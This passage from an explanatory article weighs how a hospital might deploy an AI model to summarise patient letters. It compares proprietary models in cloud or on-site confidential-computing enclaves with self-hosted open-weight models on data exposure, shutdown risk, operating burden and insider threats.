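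A hospital would have plenty of models to choose from. Dell's catalog for customers' own servers includes DeepSeek-V4, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, and there are also models from Mistral, a French company. Large models don't always need a data center. Customers can now link up to eight of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers to run large models such as Muse Spark Open, according to *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026). Such a cluster might be too slow for a whole hospital, but it would be enough to test whether the summaries are good.

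| Question | Proprietary model in a cloud enclave | Proprietary model in an enclave at the hospital | Open-weight model at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the machine? | A cloud company | The hospital | The hospital |
| Which outside companies could expose letters? | The AI company through its code, or the cloud company by tampering | The AI company through its code, if the server can send data out | None in normal operation |
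| Could a US order stop the service? | Yes | Yes, when the server next needs a key | Not a copy that is already installed |
| Who keeps it running? | The AI company and the cloud company | The hospital, with the AI company's updates | The hospital |

Using an open-weight model takes much more work, and these models are usually somewhat weaker than the best proprietary ones. That gap matters more for difficult diagnoses than for summarizing a letter. The hospital should compare the candidates on a few hundred of its own letters, with doctors checking for invented or missing facts. If an open-weight model makes no more serious errors than the proprietary one, the difference in general ability doesn't matter for this task.

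The work of running its own machines may be a bigger obstacle. The hospital would have to buy GPUs, install security updates and repair the system when it fails at night, which is a lot for an IT department of four. A European company could run the machines for it, but the hospital would then have an outside operator again and might want an enclave after all.

Self-hosting also leaves the hospital's own staff and intruders as threats. A curious technician would now work for the hospital, and a criminal who broke into its network might find the letters easier to reach than in a large cloud company's data center. Shah and Lakshmanan's *Securing Your AI Workloads with Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA* presents healthcare as a use for confidential computing on a customer's own servers. Dell sells those servers, but the idea has some merit for a large hospital because an enclave could keep the letters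 from administrators who maintain the machines and have no reason to read them.
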